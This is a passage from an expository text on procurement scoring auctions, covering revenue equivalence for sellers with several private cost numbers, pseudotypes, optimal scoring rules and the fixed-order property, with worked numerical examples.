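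Whether kinks matter can depend on the allocation. Heydenreich and colleagues consider a supplier with one unit of a divisible good and retailers who lose money on unmet demand but get nothing from a surplus. If the supplier always gives one retailer exactly what it asks for, that retailer has no reason to lie whether the supplier charges it nothing or pays it one minus its stated demand. Payments are unique up to a constant if the supplier divides the whole unit in proportion to stated demands, but not if it also caps each retailer's share at its demand. *Tropical Geometry and Mechanism Design* (2016) concludes that theorems about whole type sets are limited, since equivalence can hold for some allocations on a set and fail for others.

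In Feffer's scoring auctions, each seller's pair of costs can lie anywhere in a rectangle, so there are no gaps between possible costs. The seller's payoff from any interim outcome is linear in those costs, so it has no kinks. Two such auctions with the same *X* and *Y* must therefore give payoffs that differ by a constant.

### Winning and effort are linked

A buyer might hope to choose *X* and *Y* separately, for instance by favouring firms with low fixed costs when it awards contracts and rewarding low marginal costs when it sets effort. But both are slopes of the same surface. Where the surface is smooth enough, the rate at which its north-south slope changes as one moves east must equal the rate at which its east-west slope changes as one moves north:

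∂*X*/∂*m* = ∂*Y*/∂*f*.

For firm A in the second-score auction, both sides are about −16.7. A rise of 0.001 in A's marginal cost lowers its chance of winning by about 0.017, and the same rise in its fixed cost instead lowers its expected effort by about that amount.

Carbajal and Ely's general requirement is that the changes in payoff around any closed loop of types add up to zero. With one private number, this requirement is always met, because any loop goes back over the same path. Zheng (2000), in *Optimal Auction in a Multidimensional World*, credits Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti with showing that bidders will report several private numbers truthfully exactly when an auction satisfies both this integrability condition and monotonicity. Their work, from the 1990s, concerned auctions in which a losing bidder cares who wins.

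The link is restrictive. Suppose, for example, that the buyer requires quality 10 from every winner. Every winner's effort is then 100, so *Y* = 100*X*, and the condition becomes ∂*X*/∂*m* = 100 · ∂*X*/∂*f*. This holds only if *X* depends on the two costs through the total cost of the job, 100*m* + *f*. A firm with *m* = 0.04 and *f* = 2 has a total cost of 6, the same as firm A. No auction for this job can consistently favour one of these firms over the other, because the same bid is always best for both.

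The link also means that knowing who wins can be enough to work out everything else. Suppose that for every marginal cost *m* there is a fixed cost *F*(*m*) at which a seller earns zero. Hold *m* constant and add up the slopes in *f*:

*U*(*m*, *f*) = ∫ *X*(*m*, *z*) d*z*, with *z* running from *f* to *F*(*m*).

For firm A, *F*(0.05) is 5, and integrating the chance of winning, (5 − *z*)/6, from *z* = 1 to *z* = 5 gives 1.33 again. If two auctions have the same *X* and the same zero-payoff types, they have the same *U*. The slope of *U* in *m* then determines expected effort, and the expected payment is *U* + *mY* + *fX*.

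This argument works only if, at every marginal cost, some type earns zero. Suppose that a buyer deals with only one seller, whose marginal cost lies between 0.05 and 0.10 and whose fixed cost lies between 0 and 1. The buyer could order quality 10 at a price of 11 or quality 5 at a price of 3.50. Every type would accept either offer, so *X* is 1 throughout, and only the type with the highest marginal and fixed costs would earn zero. Yet effort would be 100 under the first offer and 25 under the second, and a seller with firm A's costs would earn 5 under the first and 1.25 under the second. For a scoring auction, one can meet the requirement by adding hypothetical sellers with higher fixed costs to the set of types, as Feffer does in his proofs, and comparing the two formats on the enlarged set.

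### Several numbers do not rank the sellers

A single private value ranks buyers from weakest to strongest, and the first-price and second-price auctions both follow that order, so *X* is the same in each. Two cost numbers do not give a single ranking of sellers. In the earlier example of break-even contracts, firm A ranks ahead under quality minus price, but firm B ranks ahead under price-per-quality.

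Zheng describes the lack of this order as one of the main obstacles to designing auctions for bidders with several private numbers. He adds that such a bidder can lie by imitating either a type with a different chance of winning or a type with the same chance that would carry out a different contract. Only the first kind of lie is possible when the type is a single number.

In the second-score auction, the scoring rule alone determines how seller types rank, because sellers bid their break-even contracts whatever the distribution of types. In the first-score auction, the ranking can also depend on that distribution. Suppose two sellers have different costs but the same break-even score, so they would tie in the second-score auction. In the first-score auction, each weighs its profit per win against its chance of winning, and the two may choose different scores. Their choices also depend on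 how many rivals are likely to bid in that range, so one seller could outbid the other in one industry and lose to it in another. Feffer therefore warns that the two formats generally have different allocation rules when sellers' private information has several dimensions, although some scoring rules keep the order of types fixed.

If the orders differ, the payoff formula still holds within each format, but the two formats have different *X*. The gap between a seller's payoffs is the difference in its chance of winning, added up over all fixed costs above its own. Suppose that sellers with *m* = 0.05 and a fixed cost between 1 and 2 are five percentage points more likely to win in the first-score auction than in the second-score auction, and that sellers with the same marginal cost and higher fixed costs are equally likely to win in both. Firm A's expected profit is then 0.05 higher in the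 first-score auction. But to calculate this gap, one must first work out the bids in the first-score auction to know who wins it.

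## Scoring rules that are linear in price

A quasilinear rule scores an offer as *v*(*q*) − *p*, the points for its quality minus its price. Under such a rule, first-score and second-score auctions rank sellers the same way, by their break-even scores, and the revenue equivalence theorem for a single private value applies almost unchanged.

### Three formats with one private cost number

In Che's 1993 model, a seller's private information is one number, θ. A higher θ raises the cost of supplying every quality level and never lowers the cost of extra quality.

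Che compared the first-score and second-score auctions with a third format, the second-preferred-offer auction. The best score also wins in this format, but the winner must match the runner-up's exact price and quality. If firms A and B made the same offers as before, A would have to deliver quality 7 at a price of 4, for a profit of 0.55 instead of the 1 it earns in the second-score auction.

Che showed that all three formats give the buyer the same expected utility if the scoring rule matches the buyer's own tastes, so that *v*(*q*) is what quality *q* is worth to the buyer. Christensen (2008), in *Levelling the Field through Scoring Auctions*, calls this a two-dimensional version of the revenue equivalence theorem.

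In Che's model, the buyer receives the runner-up's break-even score in both the second-score and second-preferred-offer auctions, because a seller's bid affects only whether it wins and it is an equilibrium for every seller to bid its break-even contract. A seller can profitably supply the break-even contract of a rival with a higher θ, because it can produce any quality more cheaply, but it would lose money supplying that of a rival with a lower θ. The winner may earn less in the second-preferred-offer auction, because it has to supply a quality that suits the runner-up's costs.

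### Why the score does not affect quality

Take a seller that must deliver a contract with score *S*. If it chooses quality *q*, it can charge *v*(*q*) − *S*, so its profit is

*v*(*q*) − cost of *q* − *S*.

The required score *S* lowers profit by the same amount at every quality level. The best quality is therefore the one that maximises *v*(*q*) minus cost, whether *S* comes from the seller's own bid or the runner-up's. If *S* rises, the seller keeps quality the same and cuts the price by the full increase. For example, when the score is quality minus price, firm A delivers quality 10 whether the required score is 0, 3 or 4, and charges 10, 7 or 6 respectively.

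Under a price-per-quality rule, however, a firm's best quality depends on the score it has to deliver. If firm A has to deliver a ratio of 0.45, each unit of quality brings in 0.45, and its best quality is 4.5. If a ratio of 0.60 is enough, each unit brings in 0.60, and its best quality is 6. Hanazono and colleagues prove in *Beyond Quasilinearity* that quality is independent of the score only under quasilinear rules, or rules that rank offers the same way.

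Once costs have settled quality, only the score is left to choose, and the seller faces the same problem as a bidder in a first-price auction. Dastidar, in *Scoring Auctions*, a set of lecture slides, writes out the resulting first-score price for *n* sellers:

*p*(θ) = *c*(*q*(θ), θ) + ∫ *c*_θ(*q*(*t*), *t*) · [(1 − *F*(*t*))/(1 − *F*(θ))]ⁿ⁻¹ d*t*, where *t* runs from θ to the highest possible value of θ.

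Here *c* is the cost, *c*_θ is the rate at which it rises with θ, *q*(θ) is the quality that type θ chooses, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that a seller's type is below *t*. The price is the seller's cost plus a margin of the same form as the one in Riley and Samuelson's formula.

In one of Dastidar's examples, the score is quality minus price, and producing quality *q* costs *q*²/2 + θ. Each of two sellers has a θ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Every seller offers quality 1 in both formats. A seller with θ = 1.4 asks for 1.90 in the second-score auction, which is its cost, and 2.20 in the first-score auction. The difference of 0.30 is its average cost advantage over a higher-cost rival, whose θ lies between 1.4 and 2 and averages 1.7.

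### Why the buyer should understate the value of quality

A scoring rule that matches the buyer's tastes leads each seller to supply the efficient quality. But Che showed that a buyer who can commit to a rule does better with one that rewards quality less than the buyer values it.

A strong seller profits because it can match a weaker seller's offer at a lower cost, and this cost advantage grows with the quality the weaker seller supplies. If the buyer gives weak sellers less reason to supply quality, strong sellers gain less from matching them. The buyer then gets lower quality when a weak seller wins but pays strong sellers less.

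Suppose each unit of quality is worth 1 to the buyer, the cost is θ*q*²/2, and each of two sellers has a θ equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. Under the truthful rule, *q* − *p*, type θ supplies quality 1/θ. The buyer's best quality for each type maximises

*q* − θ*q*²/2 − (θ − 1)*q*²/2,

where the last term accounts for the extra profit that the quality hands to stronger types. The solution is 1/(2θ − 1), and the buyer can get it by announcing the score *q*/2 + *q*²/4 − *p*. At a quality of 1/3, this rule rewards a small increase at only two thirds of its true value.

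| | Truthful rule | Che's optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quality if θ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality if θ = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Quality if θ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Buyer's expected utility | 0.307 | 0.324 |
| Winner's expected profit | 0.079 | 0.049 |

The buyer gains about 0.017 and the winner loses about 0.030, so the distortion wastes some of the total surplus.

The first-score and second-score auctions both achieve this outcome, since the same seller wins in each and supplies the same quality. The second-preferred-offer auction cannot achieve it, as Christensen notes in summarising Che, because its winner supplies the runner-up's quality. In a related result, *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) shows that, in its setting, a first-score auction with a suitable quasilinear rule is optimal among mechanisms that treat all firms alike.

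### One number in place of many

Che's sellers differ in a single number, so they are easy to rank. Asker and Cantillon showed in 2008 that a quasilinear rule also ranks sellers whose types have many dimensions. They define a seller's pseudotype as

*k* = the maximum over *q* of [*v*(*q*) − cost of *q*].

This is the seller's break-even score. When the score is quality minus price, firm A's pseudotype is 4 and firm B's is 3.

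A seller that wins and has to deliver score *S* earns *k* − *S*. If *x* is its chance of winning and *s* is the score it expects to deliver, counting a loss as zero, its expected profit is

*k* · *x* − *s*.

In an ordinary auction, a buyer with value *v* has an expected payoff of *v* · *x* − *p*, where *x* is the probability of winning and *p* is the expected payment. The expected profit of a seller bidding in a scoring auction has the same form, with the pseudotype *k* as the value of winning and the score as the payment. The seller's marginal and fixed costs affect its profit only through *k*.

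Suppose the score is again quality minus price, and the cost is *mq*²/2 + *f*. The best quality is then 1/*m*, and the pseudotype is 1/(2*m*) − *f*. A workshop with *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.4 chooses quality 2 at a cost of 1.4. A factory with *m* = 0.25 and *f* = 1.4 chooses quality 4 at a cost of 3.4. Both have a pseudotype of 0.6, because the factory's higher fixed cost exactly offsets the benefit of its lower *m*.

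Pseudotypes depend on the scoring rule, so a buyer can change them. Christensen studies firms with a marginal cost of θ and a fixed cost of *A*/θ, where *A* is the same for all firms, so firms with lower marginal costs have higher fixed costs. If the score is β√*q* − *p*, the pseudotype is (β² − 4*A*)/(4θ). When *A* is 1/4 and β is 1, every firm has a pseudotype of zero, and competition removes all profit even if the firms' costs are very different. For a smaller *A*, the buyer can still make every pseudotype zero by lowering β to 2√*A*, but this reduces quality. Christensen finds that the buyer can benefit from doing this if *A* is above 1/16 and firms differ enough.

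### Whether bids can depend on anything else

The workshop and the factory have the same expected profit from any given chance of winning and expected score, but this alone does not prove that they bid the same score. Each is indifferent between its own bid and any bid that is optimal for the other, so they could in principle bid different scores.

Asker and Cantillon show in their Theorem 1 that every equilibrium gives each type the same chance of winning and the same expected score as an equilibrium in which sellers may bid only on the basis of their pseudotypes. The converse also holds. The only possible exceptions are types that occur with probability zero.

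The proof uses the copying argument again. A seller with a higher pseudotype is at least as likely to win as one with a lower pseudotype. If the workshop and the factory had different chances of winning, the chance of winning would have to jump at *k* = 0.6. But a probability that never falls as *k* rises can jump at only countably many values of *k*, because it cannot exceed 1. When pseudotypes follow a continuous distribution, the chance that a seller's pseudotype is one of those values is zero.

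This matters to the buyer if the scoring rule differs from its preferences. Suppose the buyer values quality more than the rule does, and the workshop and the factory are equally common. If one of them won 50% of the time and the other 70%, the buyer would want the factory to win more often. Sellers would be indifferent to which one did, so without Theorem 1 the buyer's expected utility could depend on an arbitrary choice among equilibria.

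When types have several dimensions, the result needs three conditions. The rule must be quasilinear, though under some other rules a seller's profit factorises in a way that still allows a one-number summary. There must be a single contract, and types must be independent across sellers. If high fixed costs tended to occur together, for example because all firms rent land in the same city, the factory would expect weaker rivals than the workshop would. The two would then have different incentives when choosing a score, despite their equal pseudotypes.

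### From pseudotypes to bids

A quasilinear scoring auction is therefore equivalent to an ordinary auction of one object in which each bidder's value is its pseudotype. Asker and Cantillon turn this into a recipe:

1. Use the scoring rule to work out the distribution of pseudotypes.
2. Find the equilibrium bid *b*(*k*) in the ordinary auction with values drawn from that distribution.
3. In the scoring auction, bid a contract whose score is *b*(*k*).

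In a first-score auction, the seller must also use its cost-determined quality, since it will have to deliver what it offers.

Suppose there are two sellers and pseudotypes are uniform on [0, 1]. The first-price bid is half the value, so both the workshop and the factory offer a score of 0.3. The workshop offers quality 2 at a price of 1.7, and the factory offers quality 4 at a price of 3.7. In the second-score auction, both bid their break-even score of 0.6. When either wins, the rival's score is between 0 and 0.6 and averages 0.3, so the workshop receives 1.7 on average and the factory receives 3.7.

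| | Workshop (*m* = 0.5, *f* = 0.4) | Factory (*m* = 0.25, *f* = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality in both formats | 2 | 4 |
| Cost | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| First-score offer | price 1.7, score 0.3 | price 3.7, score 0.3 |
| Second-score offer | price 1.4, score 0.6 | price 3.4, score 0.6 |
| Average second-score payment on winning | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Chance of winning in both formats | 60% | 60% |
| Average profit on winning in both formats | 0.3 | 0.3 |

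The workshop could also reach a score of 0.3 with quality 3 at a price of 2.7, but its cost would then be 2.65, and its profit on winning would fall from 0.3 to 0.05. It therefore chooses quality based on its own cost, regardless of its rivals. Equivalence fixes the score at 0.3, and the split between marginal and fixed cost does not affect that choice of score.

Each seller's expected profit is *k*²/2, or 0.18, and falls at a rate of 0.6 as the fixed cost rises. As the marginal cost rises, the workshop's expected profit falls at a rate of 1.2 and the factory's at 4.8, because the factory's expected effort is four times as large.

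The recipe also justifies firm A's first-score price of 8 for quality 10, since that offer scores 2, half of A's pseudotype.

The second-preferred-offer auction is harder to extend to sellers with several cost numbers. Suppose the factory faces a rival with *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.5, whose break-even contract is quality 2 at a price of 1.5. The factory has the higher pseudotype, 0.6 against 0.5. But if it wins and has to match the rival's contract, its cost is 1.9 and it loses 0.4. Bidding the break-even contract is no longer safe, because the winner's cost of supplying the runner-up's quality can exceed the runner-up's price.

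Sellers sometimes learn their exact costs only after bidding. Asker and Cantillon point out that the buyer can then gain flexibility by making the score binding instead of the offer. If the workshop discovered after winning that its marginal cost was only 0.25, it could deliver quality 4 at a price of 3.7 instead of quality 2 at 1.7. The buyer would get the same score, and the workshop's profit would be 1.3 instead of 0.8. The analysis still holds if the pseudotype is an average over the seller's possible costs.

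### What the buyer expects

Theorem 2 of Asker and Cantillon compares formats from the buyer's side. Two scoring auctions give the buyer the same expected utility if they

- use the same quasilinear scoring rule,
- have the same allocation rule, as a function of the sellers' pseudotypes, and
- give the lowest pseudotype of each seller the same expected payoff.

The buyer's expected utility is the expected total surplus minus the sellers' expected profits. By the envelope argument, a seller's expected profit rises with *k* at a rate equal to its chance of winning. Given the second and third conditions, each seller's expected profit is therefore the same in both auctions. The surplus is also the same, because the same sellers win and the required score does not affect the quality they offer.

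Unlike Che's equivalence result, Theorem 2 does not assume that the scoring rule matches the buyer's tastes. In the example, suppose a unit of quality is really worth 1.2 to the buyer. The buyer gets 0.4 more than the score when the workshop wins and 0.8 more when the factory wins. These extra amounts are the same in both formats, so the buyer still has no reason to prefer either format.

Equivalence doesn't require sellers to have the same distribution of costs either. Suppose one seller is always a workshop with *m* = 0.5 and a fixed cost uniform on [0, 1], and the other is always a factory with *m* = 0.25 and a fixed cost uniform on [1, 2]. Their costs never overlap, but both have pseudotypes uniform on [0, 1]. They use the same score-bidding strategy, the higher pseudotype wins in both formats, and equivalence holds. It also holds for the ascending auction and for a Dutch version, in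 which the buyer gradually lowers the score it demands until a seller accepts.

Asker and Cantillon use the theorem to compare scoring with an auction in which the buyer sets a minimum quality and the lowest price wins. Because of equivalence, they can make the comparison in the second-price format, where bids are simple, and apply the result to the other formats. With a truthful scoring rule, the buyer receives the runner-up's surplus at the quality that maximizes it. In the price-only auction, the buyer receives the second-highest surplus at a single quality required of all bidders. If the workshop and the factory compete, the buyer gets 0.6 in the second-score auction. In a price-only auction, it gets 0.1 if the required quality is 2, and at most about 0.43 at any required quality.

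### When the best linear rule is not the best mechanism

The two formats remain equivalent when sellers' costs have several parameters instead of one, but Che's rule is no longer optimal. Asker and Cantillon (2010), in *Procurement when price and quality matter*, study sellers whose fixed and marginal costs can each be high or low. Under any quasilinear rule, two sellers with the same marginal cost supply the same quality, because fixed cost does not affect their choice. Under the buyer's best mechanism, these two sellers generally supply different qualities. This mechanism may also change who wins. It has no systematic bias against quality, and in some cases it requires a seller to supply more than the efficient quality.

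That mechanism is hard to use because it depends on the exact distribution of costs and the number of sellers. Asker and Cantillon therefore calculated how much of its advantage a scoring auction could capture. They measured this advantage as the buyer's gain over an auction that always produces the efficient result. In their simulations with two sellers, the best scoring auction captured more than two thirds of the gain on average. The average ranged from about 60% to 98% across their 19 main cost distributions, and for some cost values the share fell below 20%. The scoring auction did worst when sellers with low marginal costs tended to have high fixed costs, like the factory in the example.

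## When other scoring rules give equal interim outcomes

Under a quasilinear rule, every seller gains one dollar when the score it must deliver falls by one point. Under other rules, the gain depends on the quality the seller supplies, so two sellers with the same break-even score can gain different amounts from the same reduction. Two such sellers tie in a second-score auction but may therefore offer different scores in a first-score auction.

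### Why sellers with the same break-even score may bid differently

Let *P*(*s*, *q*) be the price at which quality *q* earns score *s*. A seller that wins and has to deliver score *s* chooses its quality to make the most of that price, and it earns

π(*s*, *m*) − *f*, where π(*s*, *m*) = the maximum over *q* of [*P*(*s*, *q*) − *m* · *q*^η].

Here π is the seller's operating profit, its profit before subtracting the fixed cost. The fixed cost does not affect the choice of quality, so sellers with the same marginal cost choose the same contract for any given score.

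With η = 2 and a score of quality minus price, operating profit is 1/(4*m*) − *s*, a straight line in the score. With a price-per-quality score, it is *s*²/(4*m*), which curves upwards because a seller permitted a higher ratio is paid more for each unit of quality and also finds it worthwhile to supply more units.

Hanazono, Nakabayashi and Tsuruoka (2013), in *Procurement Auctions with General Price-Quality Evaluation*, trace the curvature to two sources. The first is the seller's freedom to adjust quality, which can only bend the profit curve upwards. The second is the way the rule treats price, which can add to this bend or offset it. If a seller's technology made higher quality impossible and lower quality no cheaper, the first source would disappear, and profit would be a straight line even under price-per-quality.

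In their 2016 paper, Hanazono and colleagues compare such sellers to bidders who are not neutral towards risk, whom Maskin and Riley studied in 1984. A risk-averse bidder in a first-price auction accepts a smaller gain to improve its chance of winning. The sellers here care only about average profit, but an upward-curving profit has the opposite effect and makes them hold out for an easier score. This effect depends only on the profit's curvature, not its size. Doubling a seller's profit at every score would not change the score that maximises its chance of winning times its profit.

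Under a quality-discount rule with a constant of 2, the bid with the lowest value of price × (2 − quality) wins. In this example, η is 2. Firm C has a marginal cost of 1 and a fixed cost of 0.5, and Firm D has a marginal cost of 2 and a fixed cost of about 0.491. Both break even at a score of 0.966, so they tie in a second-score auction.

| | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even score | 0.966 | 0.966 |
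| Profit if the score may be 1.583 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Further profit if the score may be 2.2 | 0.375 | 0.331 |
| Best first-score offer against a rival whose score is evenly spread from 1.4 to 2.2 | 1.595 | 1.587 |

The two steps up in the score are the same size, but the second is worth about 9% more than the first to firm C and only 3% more to firm D. C therefore holds out for slightly more and loses to D.

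The difference is small but enough to make the order of the firms depend on the rival they face. Suppose D's fixed cost is 0.494 instead of 0.491. D then breaks even at 0.972, so C beats it in any second-score auction. In the first-score auction against the rival in the table, D offers a score of 1.590 and still beats C. Against a tougher rival, whose score is evenly spread from 1.05 to 1.2, C offers 1.084 and beats D, which offers 1.086.

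### Bidding as if the fixed cost were higher

First-score bids are easiest to find when all sellers have the same marginal cost and differ only in their fixed costs. Choosing a score then amounts to choosing an operating profit *b*. A winning seller earns *b* − *f*, where *f* is its fixed cost, and a lower *b* means a better score, so the sellers compete as if on price alone, with *f* as the cost and *b* as the price. As in the price-only auction described earlier, each seller sets *b* equal to the expected fixed cost of its closest rival, given that the rival's fixed cost is higher than its own. *Scoring auctions with non-quasilinear scoring rules* (Dastidar, 2014) derives explicit equilibria for a class of costs that includes this case, where cost is the sum of a part that depends on quality and a part that depends on the seller's type.

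Feffer extends the idea to auctions between two sellers who differ in both costs. A seller with marginal cost *m* cares only about the score its rival offers, not about the costs behind it. One can therefore replace each possible rival with a hypothetical one that offers the same score but has marginal cost *m*. The seller's chance of winning with any given score stays the same, and everyone in the new auction has the same marginal cost.

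Let *z* be the fixed cost of the rival's stand-in. The seller then asks for an operating profit of

*f̂* = E[*z* | *z* > *f*],

the average fixed cost of the stand-ins it beats. A firm with marginal cost *m* and fixed cost *f̂* would break even on exactly this offer. Feffer's imitation formula thus says that a first-score bidder offers the break-even contract of a type with its own marginal cost and a higher fixed cost:

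first-score offer of (*m*, *f*) = break-even contract of (*m*, *f̂*).

Firm A, with *m* = 0.05 and *f* = 1, illustrates the formula under quality minus price. Its possible rivals have break-even scores spread evenly from 0 to 6. A stand-in with marginal cost 0.05 and break-even score *k* has a fixed cost of 5 − *k*. The rivals A beats have break-even scores from 0 to 4, so their stand-ins' fixed costs run from 1 to 5 and average 3. Firm A therefore offers the break-even contract of a firm with a fixed cost of 3. That contract is quality 10 at a price of 5 + 3 = 8, the price found earlier.

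The stand-ins do not have to be types that could occur, but we need to know which types offer the same score. Under a quasilinear rule, these are the types with the same break-even score. Under other rules, which types offer the same score in a first-score auction may depend on the equilibrium. If so, the formula describes the bids but does not provide a way to calculate them.

Hanazono and colleagues (2016) face the same circularity. In their model, the lowest score wins, and a seller's effective cost, in units of score, is the score minus the ratio of profit to the rate at which profit rises with the score. The equilibrium bid is the expected effective cost of the closest weaker rival. Effective cost is fixed at the break-even score under a quasilinear rule, but under other rules it depends on the score offered. At a score of 1.59, for example, firm C's effective cost is 0.989 and that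 of firm D, with its original fixed cost of 0.491, is 0.974, although both break even at 0.966. Finding the bids then requires solving a differential equation for the whole distribution of scores.

### The fixed-order property

A first-score auction has the fixed-order property if a type that beats another under one distribution of types beats it under every distribution. Feffer's 2024 paper calls this "equilibrium invariance". The name "fixed-order property" comes from the abstract of a later version, *Belief Precision and Simplicity in Scoring Auctions*, on the Stanford web page *Joey Feffer*.

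Second-score auctions always have the property, because sellers bid their break-even contracts. Feffer compares it to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition in social choice theory under which a choice between two options does not depend on the other options available. The example of firms C and D shows that a first-score auction can violate it.

Feffer's main equivalence result is that, for a given scoring rule, the first-score auction has the fixed-order property if and only if it gives every type the same interim outcome as the second-score auction under every distribution of types. This property also determines how much a bidder needs to know about its rivals.

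If the interim outcomes agree, every type has the same chance of winning in both formats. A type with a better score always has a higher chance of winning, so the two formats rank the types the same way. The second-score ranking does not depend on the distribution, so the first-score ranking cannot either.

For the other direction, Feffer considers increasingly strong competition. As rivals become tougher, a seller gains less by asking for more than its costs, so its bid approaches its break-even score and the first-score ranking approaches the break-even ranking. If the first-score ranking is the same for all distributions, it must therefore be the break-even ranking.

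Suppose the first-score ranking is fixed, and types 1 and 2 have the same break-even score but type 1 beats type 2. Some types must then rank between them. As the distribution changes so that the total probability of these intermediate types approaches 1, type 1's chance of winning approaches 1, because it beats all of them, and type 2's approaches 0.

If type 2 copied type 1's score, it would make a profit whenever it won, because the two types break even at the same score and type 1 asks for an easier one. This profit does not shrink to zero as the distribution changes, because type 1 still has intermediate types to beat and keeps asking for more than its costs. Type 2's own bid almost never wins, and its profit per win is limited, so copying type 1 eventually earns more. This cannot happen in equilibrium, so types with the same break-even score must also tie in the first-score auction.

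When the rankings agree, the chances of winning also agree, and the same types earn zero. Expected effort and expected payment must then also agree, by the earlier argument from the two slopes of the payoff surface.

Because the result covers all distributions at once, a rule that lacks the fixed-order property must make the formats give different interim outcomes for at least one distribution, but they could still agree for others. Feffer writes out the model for two sellers, but he notes that several rivals affect a bidder in the same way as one strong rival whose type follows the distribution of the best among them.

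The proofs require the first-score auction to have a single symmetric equilibrium, and Feffer adapts conditions for this from the 2016 paper by Hanazono and colleagues. The inequalities in his 2024 text keep the signs of a model in which the lowest score wins, but in his model the highest score wins. With the signs corrected, the first condition is that the price a given score allows must rise with effort at a decreasing rate. The second is that, at any given score, the ratio of profit to its rate of increase must fall as marginal cost rises. This rate measures how fast profit increases as the score is lowered. Under the quality-discount rule with a constant of 2, the first condition holds for qualities up to 2/3, which includes every quality firms C and D choose above.

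### Effort at the average and average effort

The fixed-order property concerns equilibria under every possible distribution, so one could hardly check it case by case. Feffer derives a test that uses only break-even contracts. If the first-score auction has the property, then for any given marginal cost, plotting the effort in a type's break-even contract against the type's fixed cost must give a straight line.

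The reason lies in how the two formats set effort. Suppose they rank sellers in the same way, and consider a seller with marginal cost *m* that beats a rival whose stand-in has fixed cost *z*. In the second-score auction, the seller has to match the rival's break-even score, which is also the break-even score of the stand-in (*m*, *z*). The seller has the same marginal cost as the stand-in, so it delivers the stand-in's break-even contract. Its average effort per win is therefore

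E[*e*(*m*, *z*) | *z* > *f*],

where *e*(*m*, *z*) is the break-even effort of type (*m*, *z*). In the first-score auction, by the imitation formula, it delivers the break-even contract of a type with the average fixed cost, so its effort is

*e*(*m*, E[*z* | *z* > *f*]).

The formats give equal interim outcomes only if these two efforts are equal for every distribution. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a curve that bends upwards exceeds its height at the average point, and the reverse holds for a curve that bends downwards. If break-even effort curved anywhere as a function of the fixed cost, the two efforts would therefore differ for some distribution. Break-even effort must be linear in the fixed cost, though the line may be flat and need not pass through zero.

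The quality-discount rule fails the test. With a constant of 2, η = 2 and *m* = 1, a seller finds its break-even contract by minimising (*q*² + *f*) · (2 − *q*). Feffer restricts quality to between 0 and 1, and in that range the solution is

*q* = (2 − √(4 − 3*f*))/3.

| Fixed cost | Break-even quality | Break-even effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| 0.75 | 0.226 | 0.051 |
| 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

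Effort rises by 0.031 over the first step and by 0.060 over the second. Suppose a seller with *m* = 1 has a fixed cost below 0.5, and the stand-ins it beats have fixed costs of 0.5 and 1 equally often. Its effort per win would average 0.065 in the second-score auction. In the first-score auction, it would supply the break-even effort for a fixed cost of 0.75, which is 0.051, about a fifth less. But if each type's chance of winning were the same in both formats, the seller's expected effort would have to be the same too. The formats therefore cannot always pick the same winners.

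This conclusion depends on the marginal cost being private. If all sellers were known to have *m* = 1, both formats would award the contract to the seller with the lowest fixed cost, and every seller would have the same expected profit in each. But effort per win could be 0.051 in one format and 0.065 in the other, with the buyer paying 0.014 more in the second to cover the cost of the extra effort. When the marginal cost is private, expected effort is also a slope of the payoff surface, so if every type has the same expected profit in both formats, expected effort must be the same too.

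### Why linear effort is enough

Feffer states the test as an "if and only if", but the proof in his 2024 paper shows only that linearity is necessary. One can derive the converse from the operating profit π(*s*, *m*).

By the envelope argument, operating profit falls as marginal cost rises, at a rate equal to the effort the seller chooses. A seller with operating profit π at some score would break even there if its fixed cost were π. The effort it chooses is therefore the break-even effort for a fixed cost of π. If break-even effort is linear in fixed cost, say *a*(*m*) + *b*(*m*) · *f*, then

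∂π/∂*m* = −*a*(*m*) − *b*(*m*) · π.

This must hold for every score that a type or stand-in might offer. The equation is the same for each score, and only the starting value differs. Let *h*(*s*) be the operating profit at score *s* of a seller with the lowest marginal cost. Solving the equation from there gives

π(*s*, *m*) = *A*(*m*) · *h*(*s*) + *B*(*m*),

where *A*(*m*) is positive and neither *A* nor *B* depends on the score. A seller that wins at score *s* therefore earns

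*A*(*m*) · [*h*(*s*) − *k*], where *k* = (*f* − *B*(*m*))/*A*(*m*).

The factor *A*(*m*) scales the seller's profit but does not affect which score is best for the seller. Each seller acts like a contractor with cost *k* who asks for a price of *h*(*s*) in a price-only auction. The number *k* is a pseudotype for this larger class of rules, but now a lower value means a stronger seller. A seller breaks even when *h*(*s*) equals *k*, so the seller with the lowest *k* wins in both formats, whatever the distribution of types.

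The two auctions give equal interim outcomes because the average value of *h* per win is the same in both. In the second-score auction, the winner has to deliver a score at which *h* equals the runner-up's *k*. In the first-score auction, it offers a score at which *h* equals the average *k* of the rivals it beats. Operating profit is a linear function of *h*, and effort is a linear function of operating profit, so their averages are also equal across the two auctions. The payment is operating profit plus *m* times effort, so its average is the same too.

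Hanazono and colleagues had already used a similar factorisation in 2013. They assumed that each seller's profit is a common function of the score and one private number, multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the score. Sellers who share the private number then bid the same score even if their factors differ, and the same seller wins in both formats.

The reduction to a price auction resembles what *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) calls a strategic analogy. Two auctions are strategically analogous if their payoffs correspond after relabeling the bids and types. Here, an offer with score *s* becomes a price of *h*(*s*), a type (*m*, *f*) becomes a cost of *k*, and the payoffs match apart from the factor *A*(*m*).

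### Testing the three rules

Feffer applies the test to the three families of rules. The results below are for η = 2, with quality as the value term in the quasilinear rule.

| Rule | Break-even effort | Linear in *f*? | Price *h*(*s*) | Cost *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear, *q* − *p* | 1/(4*m*²) | Yes, and constant | −*s* | *f* − 1/(4*m*) |
| Price-per-quality, *p*/*q* | *f*/*m* | Yes | *s*²/4 | *m* · *f* |
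| Quality-discount, *p* · (*Q* − *q*) | (*Q* − √(*Q*² − 3*f*/*m*))²/9 | No | none | none |

Under the quasilinear rule, each firm's cost *k* is its break-even score with the sign reversed, which is −4 for firm A and −3 for firm B. The reduction is the one Asker and Cantillon use. Other increasing, concave value terms for quality change the numbers but not the result.

Under the price-per-quality rule, effort changes in proportion to the fixed cost. A seller minimises its cost per unit of quality by choosing the quality at which its variable cost equals its fixed cost. Firm A now has a cost *k* of 0.05 and firm B one of about 0.036, so B wins in both formats.

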